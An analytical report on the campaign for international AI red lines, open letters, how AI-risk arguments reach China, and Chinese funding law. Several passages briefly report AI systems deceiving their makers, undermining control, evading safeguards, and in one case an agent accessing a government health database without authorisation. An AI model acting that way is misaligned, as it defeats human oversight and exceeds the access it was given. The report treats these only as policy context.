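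Washington and Beijing dealt with each other separately, and the channel for AI incidents that they agreed on in September was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The Trump–Xi understanding that humans should take part in military decisions is closer to a red line, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as covering any "major military operation", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, so smaller strikes may fall outside it. Despite years of lobbying by the coalition Stop Killer Robots, states gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" on a possible accord on autonomous weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

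On 24 November, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risk within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify risks. Governments had therefore effectively missed the deadline, and Guterres was asking for something similar by late 2027.

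### Why the wording is often vague

The Future of Life Institute has organised two larger letters. It published the first, usually called the pause letter, in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The second, the Statement on Superintelligence, followed a month after the red lines launch.

| | Pause letter (March 2023) | Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) | Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) |
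|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | CeSIA, The Future Society, CHAI | Future of Life Institute |
| Key wording | "pause for at least 6 months" | "clear and verifiable red lines" | "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" |
| Signatures | More than 33,000 | More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations (July 2026) | More than 100,000 |
| Chinese signatories | A few researchers, such as Yi Zeng | Scientists including Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng; four or more organisations, including Z.ai | Scientists including Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang |
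| Demand | Laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4; governments step in if they refuse | Governments agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | No superintelligence before broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Result | No leading laboratory announced a pause | No enforceable international agreement by late November 2026 | Neither Washington nor Beijing has adopted a ban |

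The signature totals measure different things. Anyone could sign the Future of Life Institute's letters, so a large total shows public support. The red lines organisers review every submission and accept only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement". They care more about who signs than how many do, because the list is meant to impress diplomats.

Vague wording helps a letter attract prominent signatories. The pause letter was specific enough for anyone to check whether laboratories had complied, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. Two months later all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", which they could do without changing their plans.

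The signed text of the Global Call for AI Red Lines contains no specific red lines, but the questions and answers below it on the campaign's site give ten examples, with a note that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines". Journalists can see what the organisers have in mind, and signatories do not have to agree with it. One example is a ban on AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, which an institute with ties to the Chinese state would find awkward to demand. Another is a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, a rule the US government has resisted. Leaving such examples out of the signed text allows the list of organisations to include Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, as well as PauseAI, Taiwan AI Labs and a New Zealand peace group.

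But exact wording does not always drive away Chinese signatories. Yao and Zhang signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and Zhipu's chief executive had signed the 2024 statement, which named specific dangers such as systems that replicate themselves. No government is known to want an AI system that copies itself without permission, so a Chinese scientist risks little by opposing one. Exact wording probably deters signatories when it forbids something their government or employer already does or plans to do. If so, being exact about loss of control would deter fewer Chinese signatories than being exact about surveillance or weapons.

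Governments protect themselves with vague wording too. In Paris, developers agreed to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets a company continue as before. The signatories also recognised the value "of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information about incidents.

### Pressure from abroad

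Campaigners who make no headway in Washington can use an old method, which the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called the boomerang pattern in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). Activists whose own government ignores them take their case to allies abroad, who persuade other states or international organisations to put pressure on that government.

One case is Argentina in the late 1970s, when the military government was abducting and killing its opponents. Argentine groups could achieve little at home, so they and exiles took their evidence to human rights organisations and foreign officials. The evidence had an effect because the junta wanted support that the United States could withhold. The United States cut military aid, and in 1978 the junta agreed to admit human rights investigators from the Organization of American States in return for export credit that the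 Carter administration had been holding back.

American AI campaigners can take their case to Finland, Norway or Canada, whose leaders endorsed the September call, but none of those governments can withhold anything that would change US policy. The United States is home to the leading AI companies and the main designer of their chips, and it provides much of the military protection that its allies rely on. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He was speaking in September 2026 at the Security Council's first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI, where no one could penalise him for saying so.

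Foreign governments have more influence over American companies, which want to sell their products abroad. Emmanuel Macron said France would promote European regulation and push the Americans, Canadians and others to follow, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). Bessent attended Macron's meeting on AI risks in Paris. The United States did not sign the declaration, but three of its largest AI developers did. This is a weaker boomerang than Argentina's because the companies' promises are voluntary, but the European Union could make similar promises a condition of selling in its market.

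The method runs into difficulty at an earlier stage with China, because it requires domestic groups that are willing to oppose their government and able to seek help abroad. The prominent Chinese signatories mostly work at universities or institutes that advise the state, and they will not ask a foreign government such as Finland's to put pressure on Beijing.

Keck and Sikkink also describe how campaigners can gain leverage without aid or trade, by publicly holding governments to promises they have already made. The red lines organisers try this by pointing out that the United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a text against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The nuclear example is good, but the UNESCO one is weaker because the text is a recommendation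 with no legal force and the United States was not a member when UNESCO adopted it in 2021.

The subject of a campaign also matters. Keck and Sikkink found that networks did best when they could show bodily harm to vulnerable people and a short chain of causes leading to someone responsible. Loss of control has a long and disputed chain of causes, and its worst harms have not happened. Harm to children is much easier to campaign on. The launch press release mentioned recent suicides and delusions linked to AI before larger dangers. A Greek account of the launch, InfoCom's *Παγκόσμια συμμαχία απαιτεί δεσμευτικά όρια για την αποτροπή κινδύνων από την ΤΝ* (2025), describes eight possible red lines, none of them about children. By July 2026 the organisers had added children's safety and mass persuasion. In November, Macron used the word "ban" in reference to AI that endangers children.

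### Who decides which dangers get a campaign

Charli Carpenter, an American political scientist, studied causes that never attract an international campaign. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), she argues that a few central organisations act as gatekeepers, including Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross in arms control. Smaller groups, donors and governments take an issue seriously once the gatekeepers adopt it, and issues they decline usually fail to gain support. Gatekeepers consider the scale of the harm, but also whether an issue fits their mandate, who is bringing it to them and how it would affect their relations with other organisations. In one of her cases, a handful of academics had been warning about autonomous weapons for years, but an international campaign formed only after Human Rights Watch adopted the issue in 2012.

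The same people often appear in several of the central organisations in AI-risk advocacy. Nicolas Miailhe, who signed the call, co-founded both The Future Society and AI Safety Connect. Mark Nitzberg, the third organiser named on the campaign's site, runs CHAI and is interim head of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose Paris conference later hosted a workshop on red lines. Max Tegmark signed as president of the Future of Life Institute, which funds another signatory, the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. These ties explain how a small team could assemble such a long list of signatories. They also mean that if this circle overlooks a danger, people concerned about it will struggle to find another sponsor of the same standing.

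The organisers see agreement in the results of their workshops, but Carpenter's work would suggest caution. They held six workshops in five countries in six months, and they report that the same six dangers "surfaced independently" at each one: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. But the campaign had convened the workshops and had already published a list of examples that covered most of these subjects, so the participants had suggestions to work from. Mass surveillance and nuclear command were on the published list but are not among the six. Perhaps participants thought them less urgent, or perhaps mass surveillance is too divisive for a campaign that wants Chinese support. An independent group could test the finding by running similar workshops without the list.

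### How to tell whether a letter worked

A government or company that does what an open letter demands may have been planning to do so anyway. A few weeks after the 2023 pause letter appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, which a campaigner could claim as a pause. OpenAI's own schedule is a better explanation, because the company had only just released GPT-4 and Altman criticised the letter in the same appearance for lacking technical nuance.

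Everything that governments did in the autumn of 2026 may likewise have been a response to AI incidents rather than to the red lines campaign. The Hugging Face break-in came in July, and on the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database. The timing supports this explanation. In the ten months before the end of July, the campaign's organisers recorded workshops, conversations with diplomats from over 20 countries and new signatories, but no government that had adopted their demand. Within four months of the break-in, leaders had issued both the September call and the Paris Declaration. The leaders who signed the September call also cited AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

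Campaigners could reply that their work gave ministers ideas to use when the crisis came. This is plausible, and the most direct test would be to look for an early draft with a passage copied from the campaign's text, or an official's note that credits one of its briefings. Shared ideas are weaker evidence, because they may have come from elsewhere. The September call and the red lines campaign both propose an international body to verify AI safety, but OpenAI's leaders and Guterres had both floated a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2023. Shared wording is not much stronger evidence. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*), but the Beijing scientists were using the phrase in 2024.

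Comparing governments would also help show whether the workshops changed minds. If they did, countries that attended should have moved further than similar countries that stayed away. The campaign says representatives of the European Union, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark took part, among others. Consistent with an effect, Singapore, Canada and the European Commission's president endorsed the September call. But Britain did not, and Norway, which helped to launch the call, is not on the campaign's list. The organisers also met others whose countries they did not name, who may have included Norwegian diplomats. Even a perfect match between attendance and endorsement would not prove that the workshops changed minds, because governments that already care about AI risk are the most likely to send someone.

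A campaign's measured effect also depends on what counts as success. Keck and Sikkink distinguish five levels of influence: putting an issue on the agenda, changing what governments say, changing official procedures, changing policy and changing what states do. The evidence for the red lines campaign's influence is strongest at the lower levels. UNESCO has made red lines the theme of a subgroup in its network of civil society groups and academics, which would probably not have happened without the campaign. The evidence that the campaign changed the agenda as a whole is weaker. According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly in 2026, compared with five in 2022, but the release of ChatGPT between those dates could also explain the increase.

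Organisers have an incentive to define support broadly. The Global Call for AI Red Lines site lists US Vice President JD Vance among the leaders who have "voiced support for binding international guardrails on AI". That is hard to reconcile with what his government has told the UN two years in a row.

The influence of an open letter is hard to assess even when the signatories work in the same buildings as the people they want to persuade. Employees of AI companies published one such letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The similar title suggests that he had the letter in mind, but it does not show that the letter changed his view. The Hugging Face break-in is a possible cause here too. An internal draft or message from before July would be stronger evidence than the title.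 Campaigns could gather evidence of their own influence by recording each official's position before a briefing and again some months later, and by briefing some governments earlier than others to compare the two groups.

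## How AI-risk arguments reach China, and the laws that limit foreign money

Foreign campaigners cannot hold protests in Beijing or back a candidate there, so their arguments about AI risk reach Chinese officials through scientists who meet foreign colleagues, organisations based in China, and journalists and bloggers who translate Western essays. These routes need little foreign money inside China, which helps because Chinese law makes such money hard to bring in.

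### Scientists' meetings

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have taken place four times: near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. Andrew Yao convened the first meeting with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists everyone who signed the four joint statements.

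The scientists' proposals became more specific over time. Near Oxford they agreed only that the world needed coordinated action on safety research and governance. In Beijing they cited the cooperation that helped avert nuclear war, and proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice they proposed enforcing the red lines by requiring developers to show their own governments that their systems would not cross them, and said states could make market access depend on meeting global standards, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In Shanghai they focused on deception, citing cases in which existing systems had undermined their makers' attempts to control them, and called for an international body to help verify compliance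 with red lines.

About half of the 32 signatories of the Shanghai statement were based in China. They included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the industry ministry. Both are much closer to government than an ordinary academic is. Companies are less well represented. Staff of Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun have each signed at least one statement, but nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI has. Sam Bowman of Anthropic is the only signatory listed as an employee of a leading American developer.

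A government can sometimes attract people who would be awkward for a private organiser to invite. Singapore held its own scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026, and Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists a participant from Huawei, a company under heavy American sanctions. It also lists Pan Xudong of Fudan University, who had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, so the two series draw partly on the same scientists.

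The Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI and later became a separate nonprofit (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). Its known donors are all Western. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made two grants totalling $1,167,513 (*Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses*). Jaan Tallinn gave $500,000 in 2024 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *Initiative Committee*). The Packard Foundation gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 (*SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*).

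These grants total about $2.1 million over several years, which is small compared with Coefficient's research grants. Some of the money paid for the forum's other policy work. Two Chinese institutions, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, were partners in the Shanghai meeting and may have covered some of its costs.

In both Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' account, and the unnamed officials had good reason to be polite to their guests. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, offers better evidence that international contact matters. It traces Chinese interest in frontier AI risk to a small group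 of scientists in the late 2010s. When prominent Chinese figures attended the 2023 Bletchley summit in Britain and signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, AI safety gained legitimacy in China as a possible policy priority, though one ranked below economic growth.

On this account, some of the Chinese scientists were already worried about AI and did not need foreign meetings to persuade them. The meetings gave the scientists standing at home. An official who might ignore one professor's fear of runaway AI has more reason to listen if the professor has just discussed it with a Nobel laureate and a British prime minister. The meetings' effect is hard to measure, because the Chinese participants might have given their government similar advice anyway.

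### Organisations based in China

Concordia AI, in Beijing, has the closest ties to Western AI safety groups. Its founder, Brian Tse, worked at a deep-learning hardware start-up at Tsinghua, became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Britain, and around 2019 advised OpenAI on how to release its early language models. In an interview for *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he called Concordia an "independent social enterprise", roughly a business with a social purpose.

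Tse described three kinds of work. Concordia's staff sit on national standards committees and advise government bodies. They help AI companies and laboratories write safety policies, and worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory to write a framework for managing severe risks. They also hold international forums and publish research in English on Chinese AI policy. An argument that Tse hears in Berkeley can therefore reach a Chinese standards committee without any foreign organisation lobbying for it.

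A group that depends on access to officials is unlikely to attack them publicly, but it can still criticise AI models. AI Safety in China, Concordia's newsletter, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia has evaluated Chinese models as well as foreign ones, so its findings can embarrass companies whose cooperation it needs.

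Concordia also brings information out of China. In October 2026 a delegation briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to AI safety, according to a Politico report relayed in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026). The group also met technology companies in New York and Washington, attended an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and took part in events around the UN General Assembly. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

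Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, said that American researchers were especially interested in whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did the same. They also wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Concordia's staff are well placed to answer the second question because they work with some of those companies, but they can offer only an informed guess on the first because they have no authority to speak for Beijing. That guess may still be useful to an engineer who has assumed that China would never slow down. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Tse, had recently heard that assumption at a Berkeley conference, including from staff of leading AI companies.

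The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, launched in September 2024, is more closely tied to the state. Its head is Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He has signed three of the four IDAIS statements and joined a panel on existential risk that the American senator Bernie Sanders held in April 2026. The institute is not China's official counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere, although its English abbreviation, Beijing-AISI, resembles theirs.

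The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, has a better claim to that role and describes itself as the counterpart to other countries' institutes. In Chinese it is called a network, which is more accurate, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Tsinghua provides its address, telephone number and many of its leading staff. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* lists other members, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Peking University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, but not Zeng's institute. CnAISDA has no budget or staff of its own, according to ChinaTalk.

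Canada and France also built their institutes from existing centres, so this loose structure does not by itself show that China is less serious. It does make it harder to know what the association can do, because CnAISDA has to rely on members with other duties, while a British or American testing institute can assign its own employees to examine a model. But CnAISDA's members already do much of the work of a safety institute. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* credits CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) with all three core functions it considers: research and testing, standards, and international cooperation.

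These institutions also connect CnAISDA to the IDAIS meetings, since at least eight signatories of the IDAIS statement in Shanghai worked for CnAISDA members. A proposal from an IDAIS meeting can therefore reach CnAISDA through its members' own staff, which makes it more likely to be considered. But a foreign visitor who meets IDAIS, CnAISDA and Tsinghua separately may hear from the same few people three times and mistake this for broad Chinese agreement.

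### Translation

Western essays on AI risk also reach China without any meetings. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) presents a GovAI fellow's research on mainland Chinese coverage of four essays. "Situational Awareness", by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, recommend strategies for the United States or for states in general. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, imagines a race between the United States and China to superintelligence. "The Adolescence of Technology", by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, describes the dangers of powerful AI and possible defences.

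"AI 2027" and Amodei's essay each attracted more than 20 Chinese articles and probably more than a million readers, while "Superintelligence Strategy" attracted only six articles. Most of the coverage came from technology and finance outlets, including the WeChat accounts AI Era and Synced, which have millions of followers each. The only state-affiliated organisations to discuss the essays were The Paper, a state media outlet that covered two of them, and a state-backed think tank that discussed "Superintelligence Strategy".

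Of the 61 sources, 85% presented the essays without taking a position on whether they were right. AI Era called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he supports American export controls and his essay treats the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay.

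Writers often left out or softened passages hostile to the party. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the party. The fellow thinks individual writers and editors made most of these cuts, since the originals are freely available in China and some outlets did discuss the rivalry. Readers' preference for technology news over geopolitics may also explain some of the cuts.

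The cuts probably help the warning about loss of control to spread, because a Chinese editor can publish it without having to defend an attack on the party. But they also change the argument. Amodei wants to reduce the danger partly by keeping advanced chips from China, and someone who reads only the softened version will learn about the danger but not this remedy. Officials who read English will see both the warning and the remedy, so even if an essay spreads among Chinese engineers, that does not show that the government will find it equally acceptable.

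One person classified the 61 sources in the sample, and the published article does not explain how they searched for them or whether anyone checked the classifications. The figure of 18% for Amodei's essay represents about four articles, so two or three more would have changed it considerably. All four essays were already famous in the West, and obscure ones may get no Chinese coverage. View counts do not show how many different people read an article, or whether any of them were policymakers. Neutral coverage does not mean agreement, since a journalist can summarise a prediction without believing it.

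The fellow suggests that foreign participants in dialogues with China can assume that technically minded colleagues know the basic arguments, which leaves more time to discuss policy. This seems reasonable for scientists and engineers. The further claim that commentators may influence policymakers rests on Matt Sheehan's research into how Chinese academics and journalists bring ideas from foreign debates into regulation. The media sample cannot test that claim. A better test would compare the coverage with later Chinese policy drafts and look for ideas or examples that came from a particular essay.

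### What Chinese law requires

Foreign donors who want to fund more of this work in China face two laws from 2016. The Charity Law requires Chinese charities to register with the civil affairs authorities, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. Since a 2023 revision, Article 4 has also put charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wants private money for schools, hospitals and poverty relief, but does not want charities to set their own political agenda.

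The Overseas NGO Law, which took effect in 2017, makes the police the main supervisors of foreign nonprofits in China, through the Ministry of Public Security and its provincial bureaus. A foreign group can open a representative office if a Chinese government body in its field agrees to sponsor it and the police then register it. It can instead run a temporary project of up to a year with an approved Chinese partner, such as a university or a registered charity, which files the project with the police.

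An American foundation that wants to pay a small Chinese nonprofit to study loss of control cannot just send the money, because the law forbids unregistered foreign groups to fund activities in China directly or indirectly. The foundation must find a sponsor and open an office, or find a Chinese partner willing to put its name on the filing. The money must then go through the office's registered bank account or the partner's. The police can question staff and inspect premises and accounts. Each step gives a Chinese institution the chance to refuse, and a cautious university may do so just because "loss of control" sounds political.

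Foreign universities and scientific institutes can cooperate with Chinese ones under separate, older rules, so a joint research project between two computer science departments may not need a police filing. This favours technical research over advocacy and established universities over new groups. The law bars foreign groups from funding political activity in China, and a campaign to make Beijing halt AI development would very likely count as political.

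ChinaTalk cites Shawn Shieh, a research associate at the British charity ODI, who found that after the law many Chinese nonprofits went from receiving 80–90% of their money from abroad to receiving 80–90% from Chinese sources. Shieh was describing nonprofits in general, including groups much older than the field of AI safety. The law may not have caused the whole change, because Chinese philanthropy had grown quickly since the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. But an AI safety group that started after 2017 could never have relied on foreign grants as earlier Chinese nonprofits had.

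Western funders interested in China mostly support organisations outside the country. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab, about a third of it conditional on matching gifts from other donors, and $336,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub. It lists no organisation based in mainland China. Funding experts in Oxford can help Western readers understand Chinese policy, but it does little to support researchers in China.

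### Whether China lacks money or belief

A ChinaTalk writer argues that the main obstacle to AI safety in China is a lack of money rather than a lack of concern. The writer met talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but could find only poorly funded doctoral programmes and a handful of other positions. In San Francisco or London, the same people could have had well-paid careers.

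China trails America much further in charitable giving than in billionaire wealth. Forbes counts 539 Chinese billionaires with $2.2 trillion, about a quarter of what American billionaires own. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, while American ones received $557 billion, about 27 times as much. Companies supplied 77% of the Chinese donations, and most of the money went to established causes such as health and education. Giving to a school pleases local officials, but a company gains little from funding independent research on AI risk and may attract unwanted attention.

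The argument is persuasive for independent groups but weaker for the field as a whole, because state-backed institutions have expanded their safety work. Tse's staff counted about 31 Chinese groups that had published several papers on AI safety by 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a dedicated safety programme, accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia's database of frontier safety research, and released a safety platform called Shu'an in 2026. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the national standards body's working group on AI safety. Beijing-AISI and CnAISDA are less than three years old.

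Papers and new institutions are an imperfect measure of growth in safety work, though. CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory all have much wider missions, and BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory also make AI more capable. Safety work competes with other work for money inside each institution, so outsiders would need to see the safety budgets to know how much it has grown. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 World AI Conference, one contributor thought it was still unclear whether signals from the leadership would speed up technical safety research or only tighten control of the industry.

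Companies pay for safety too. AI products must be on a government list before they can launch to the Chinese public, which creates steady commercial demand for vendors who help with the filing. The list had more than 6,000 entries when ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* described these vendors. But a company that needs approval will mostly buy whatever the regulator checks, and has less reason to pay for research on whether a future system might escape human control. According to AI Safety in China, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, set up a new safety department in 2026, and this may lead to broader work.

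Money and belief are also hard to separate when the state provides most of the money. A young researcher may be deeply worried about AI and still find no funded job, partly because officials believe growth matters more than safety. Singer and colleagues' finding that safety came second to growth fits this. ChinaTalk's argument therefore applies more to people who want to work on AI safety than to the government.

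More state money would probably produce more research and better testing, but it would be much less likely to produce a Chinese equivalent of PauseAI, because a state institute will not organise protests against state policy. Independent Western groups have often worked on ideas for years before governments took an interest. A ChinaTalk writer thinks China's state-centred system makes such early work harder. Chinese scientists can still raise unpopular dangers, as Zeng and Yao have done, but both already had secure positions and international reputations.

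### China beside Russia and India

China's restrictions apply to foreign nonprofits in general and were not a response to AI. Russia and India also have foreign-influence laws that make groups with foreign money or direction register, disclose or stop, though the laws work differently in each country.

| | China | Russia | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | Overseas NGO Law (2016) | Foreign-agents law (2012, replaced by a broader one in 2022) | Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (2010, tightened in 2020) |
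| Who must register | Foreign nonprofits working in China | Groups and people whom the state considers under foreign influence | Indian groups that receive foreign donations |
| Supervisor | Police | Justice Ministry | Home Ministry |
| Effect on a foreign grant | It must go through a registered office or an approved Chinese partner | The recipient risks the "foreign agent" label and the restrictions that come with it | It must arrive in an account at one bank branch in New Delhi, and the recipient cannot pass it on to another group |

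Russia relies mainly on the stigma of the "foreign agent" label. The 2012 law covered nonprofits that received foreign money and engaged in "political activity", which officials interpreted very broadly. Since 2022 the authorities have not had to show that any foreign money was received. The Dynasty Foundation, which funded Russian science, closed in 2015 after the Justice Ministry put it on the register of foreign agents. Its money came from its Russian founder, Dmitry Zimin, who kept it in accounts abroad. A foundation for AI research could face the same treatment even if all its donors were Russian.

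India restricts foreign donations less, but it can cut off an organisation's access to them. To accept foreign money, a group needs either a registration, which lasts five years, or permission for a particular donation. In January 2024, the Home Ministry cancelled the registration of the Centre for Policy Research, a leading think tank that relied heavily on foreign grants. India also bans groups from passing foreign donations on, so an Indian group could not use them to make small grants like BlueDot Impact's.

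Many countries restrict foreign funding of civil society. Darin Christensen and Jeremy Weinstein's *Defunding Dissent* (2013) examined 98 countries and found that 51 restricted or prohibited it. The paper concluded that governments tend to crack down when they feel vulnerable to challenges at home. Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash's *Hands Off My Regime!* (2016) studied 153 low- and middle-income countries and found that 39 adopted laws restricting foreign money for local groups between 1993 and 2012. Countries that received more foreign aid were more likely to adopt such laws, especially after competitive elections, when the winners had reason to fear that the money would help their opponents.

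Russia fits this pattern well, since its parliament passed the law in July 2012, a few months after mass protests over elections. China fits it only in part, because its leaders face no competitive national elections, but they have long feared that foreign-funded groups could help organise opposition, as they believe happened in Georgia and Ukraine. Both studies predate the Chinese law, and their correlations across many countries cannot establish why one government acted.

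If the pattern holds, Western donors could make access worse by spending more of their growing budgets in China, especially as some will own shares in the American companies that compete with Chinese ones. A few grants to a university laboratory may attract little notice, but a large programme to build Chinese advocacy groups would look much more like the foreign political funding that these laws were written to stop, whatever the donors thought about AI.

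## Why a government discounts advice that comes from a rival

An argument can reach the right official without changing policy. A Chinese official who reads an American warning about loss of control may doubt that the Americans believe it. The official may accept the warning but think the proposed limit would leave China further behind, or expect American laboratories to break the rules in secret. A leader who accepts the whole argument may still gain more at home by rejecting foreign advice. American officials can discount a Chinese proposal for the same reasons.

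Several of these reasons can apply at once, and governments rarely admit which one decided the matter. But each predicts different behaviour.

| Reason for refusing | What the government should do if this reason is decisive |
|---|---|
| Doubt about the sender's motive | Take the same warning seriously when its own scientists give it, or when the sender pays a price for giving it |
| Fear of losing relative position | Admit the danger and regulate its own companies, but refuse any limit that helps the rival more |
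| Fear of being cheated | Accept limits that it can check and refuse those it cannot, whoever proposes them |
| Gain at home from defiance | Refuse loudly in public, but accept similar terms in private or under another name |

Cases in which only one thing changes are the most useful. Suppose Beijing turned down an American proposal and later accepted almost the same text from Singapore. Fear of falling behind and fear of cheating could not easily explain the difference, because the terms and the inspections would be the same. The remaining explanations would be distrust of American motives and defiance, and a private American offer could help show which mattered more. Analysts can apply the same test to the Chinese reactions to American calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Official statements are weaker evidence, because a government that fears falling behind would rather accuse its rival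 of bad faith than admit to weakness.

### Doubt about the sender's motive

A warning is evidence of danger only if the sender is more likely to give it when there is danger than when there is none. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much this matters. The numbers in the following example are invented.

An official thinks there is a 30% chance that a danger is real. A sincere foreign expert would warn of it 90% of the time if it is real and 20% of the time if it is not, since honest experts make mistakes. A self-interested expert, who wants to slow the official's country down, would warn of it 90% of the time either way. After a warning, the official's new estimate is the probability that the danger is real and the expert warns of it, divided by the total probability of a warning.

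If the official is certain that all the experts are sincere, the result is:

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 ÷ 0.41 = 0.66

Now suppose the official thinks that 80% of the experts are self-interested. The chance of a warning if the danger is real is still 0.9, because both kinds of expert give one at that rate. The chance of a false alarm rises to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76, and the result becomes:

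(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.76) = 0.27 ÷ 0.802 = 0.34

The warning would barely change the mind of even an unprejudiced official who understands the science. It also lowers the official's estimate of the chance that the expert is sincere from 20% to about 10%, because self-interested experts give warnings much more often than sincere ones do.

The result changes if warnings become expensive. Suppose self-interested experts now give them only 10% of the time, while sincere experts behave as before. The chance of a warning is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 if the danger is real and 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12 if it is not:

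(0.3 × 0.26) ÷ (0.3 × 0.26 + 0.7 × 0.12) = 0.078 ÷ 0.162 = 0.48

The official now also thinks there is a 51% chance that the expert is sincere, so the next warning will be more credible. Political scientists call such a warning a costly signal, which is evidence of sincerity because an insincere party would lose too much by sending it. The potential loss has to deter insincere senders more than sincere ones. If it also prevented half of the sincere warnings, the official's belief would reach only 42%.

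Andrew Kydd applied this idea to the end of the Cold War in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. A leader who planned to attack Western Europe would have been unlikely to do that, so the cut gave Western governments better evidence of his intentions than another speech about peace could have.

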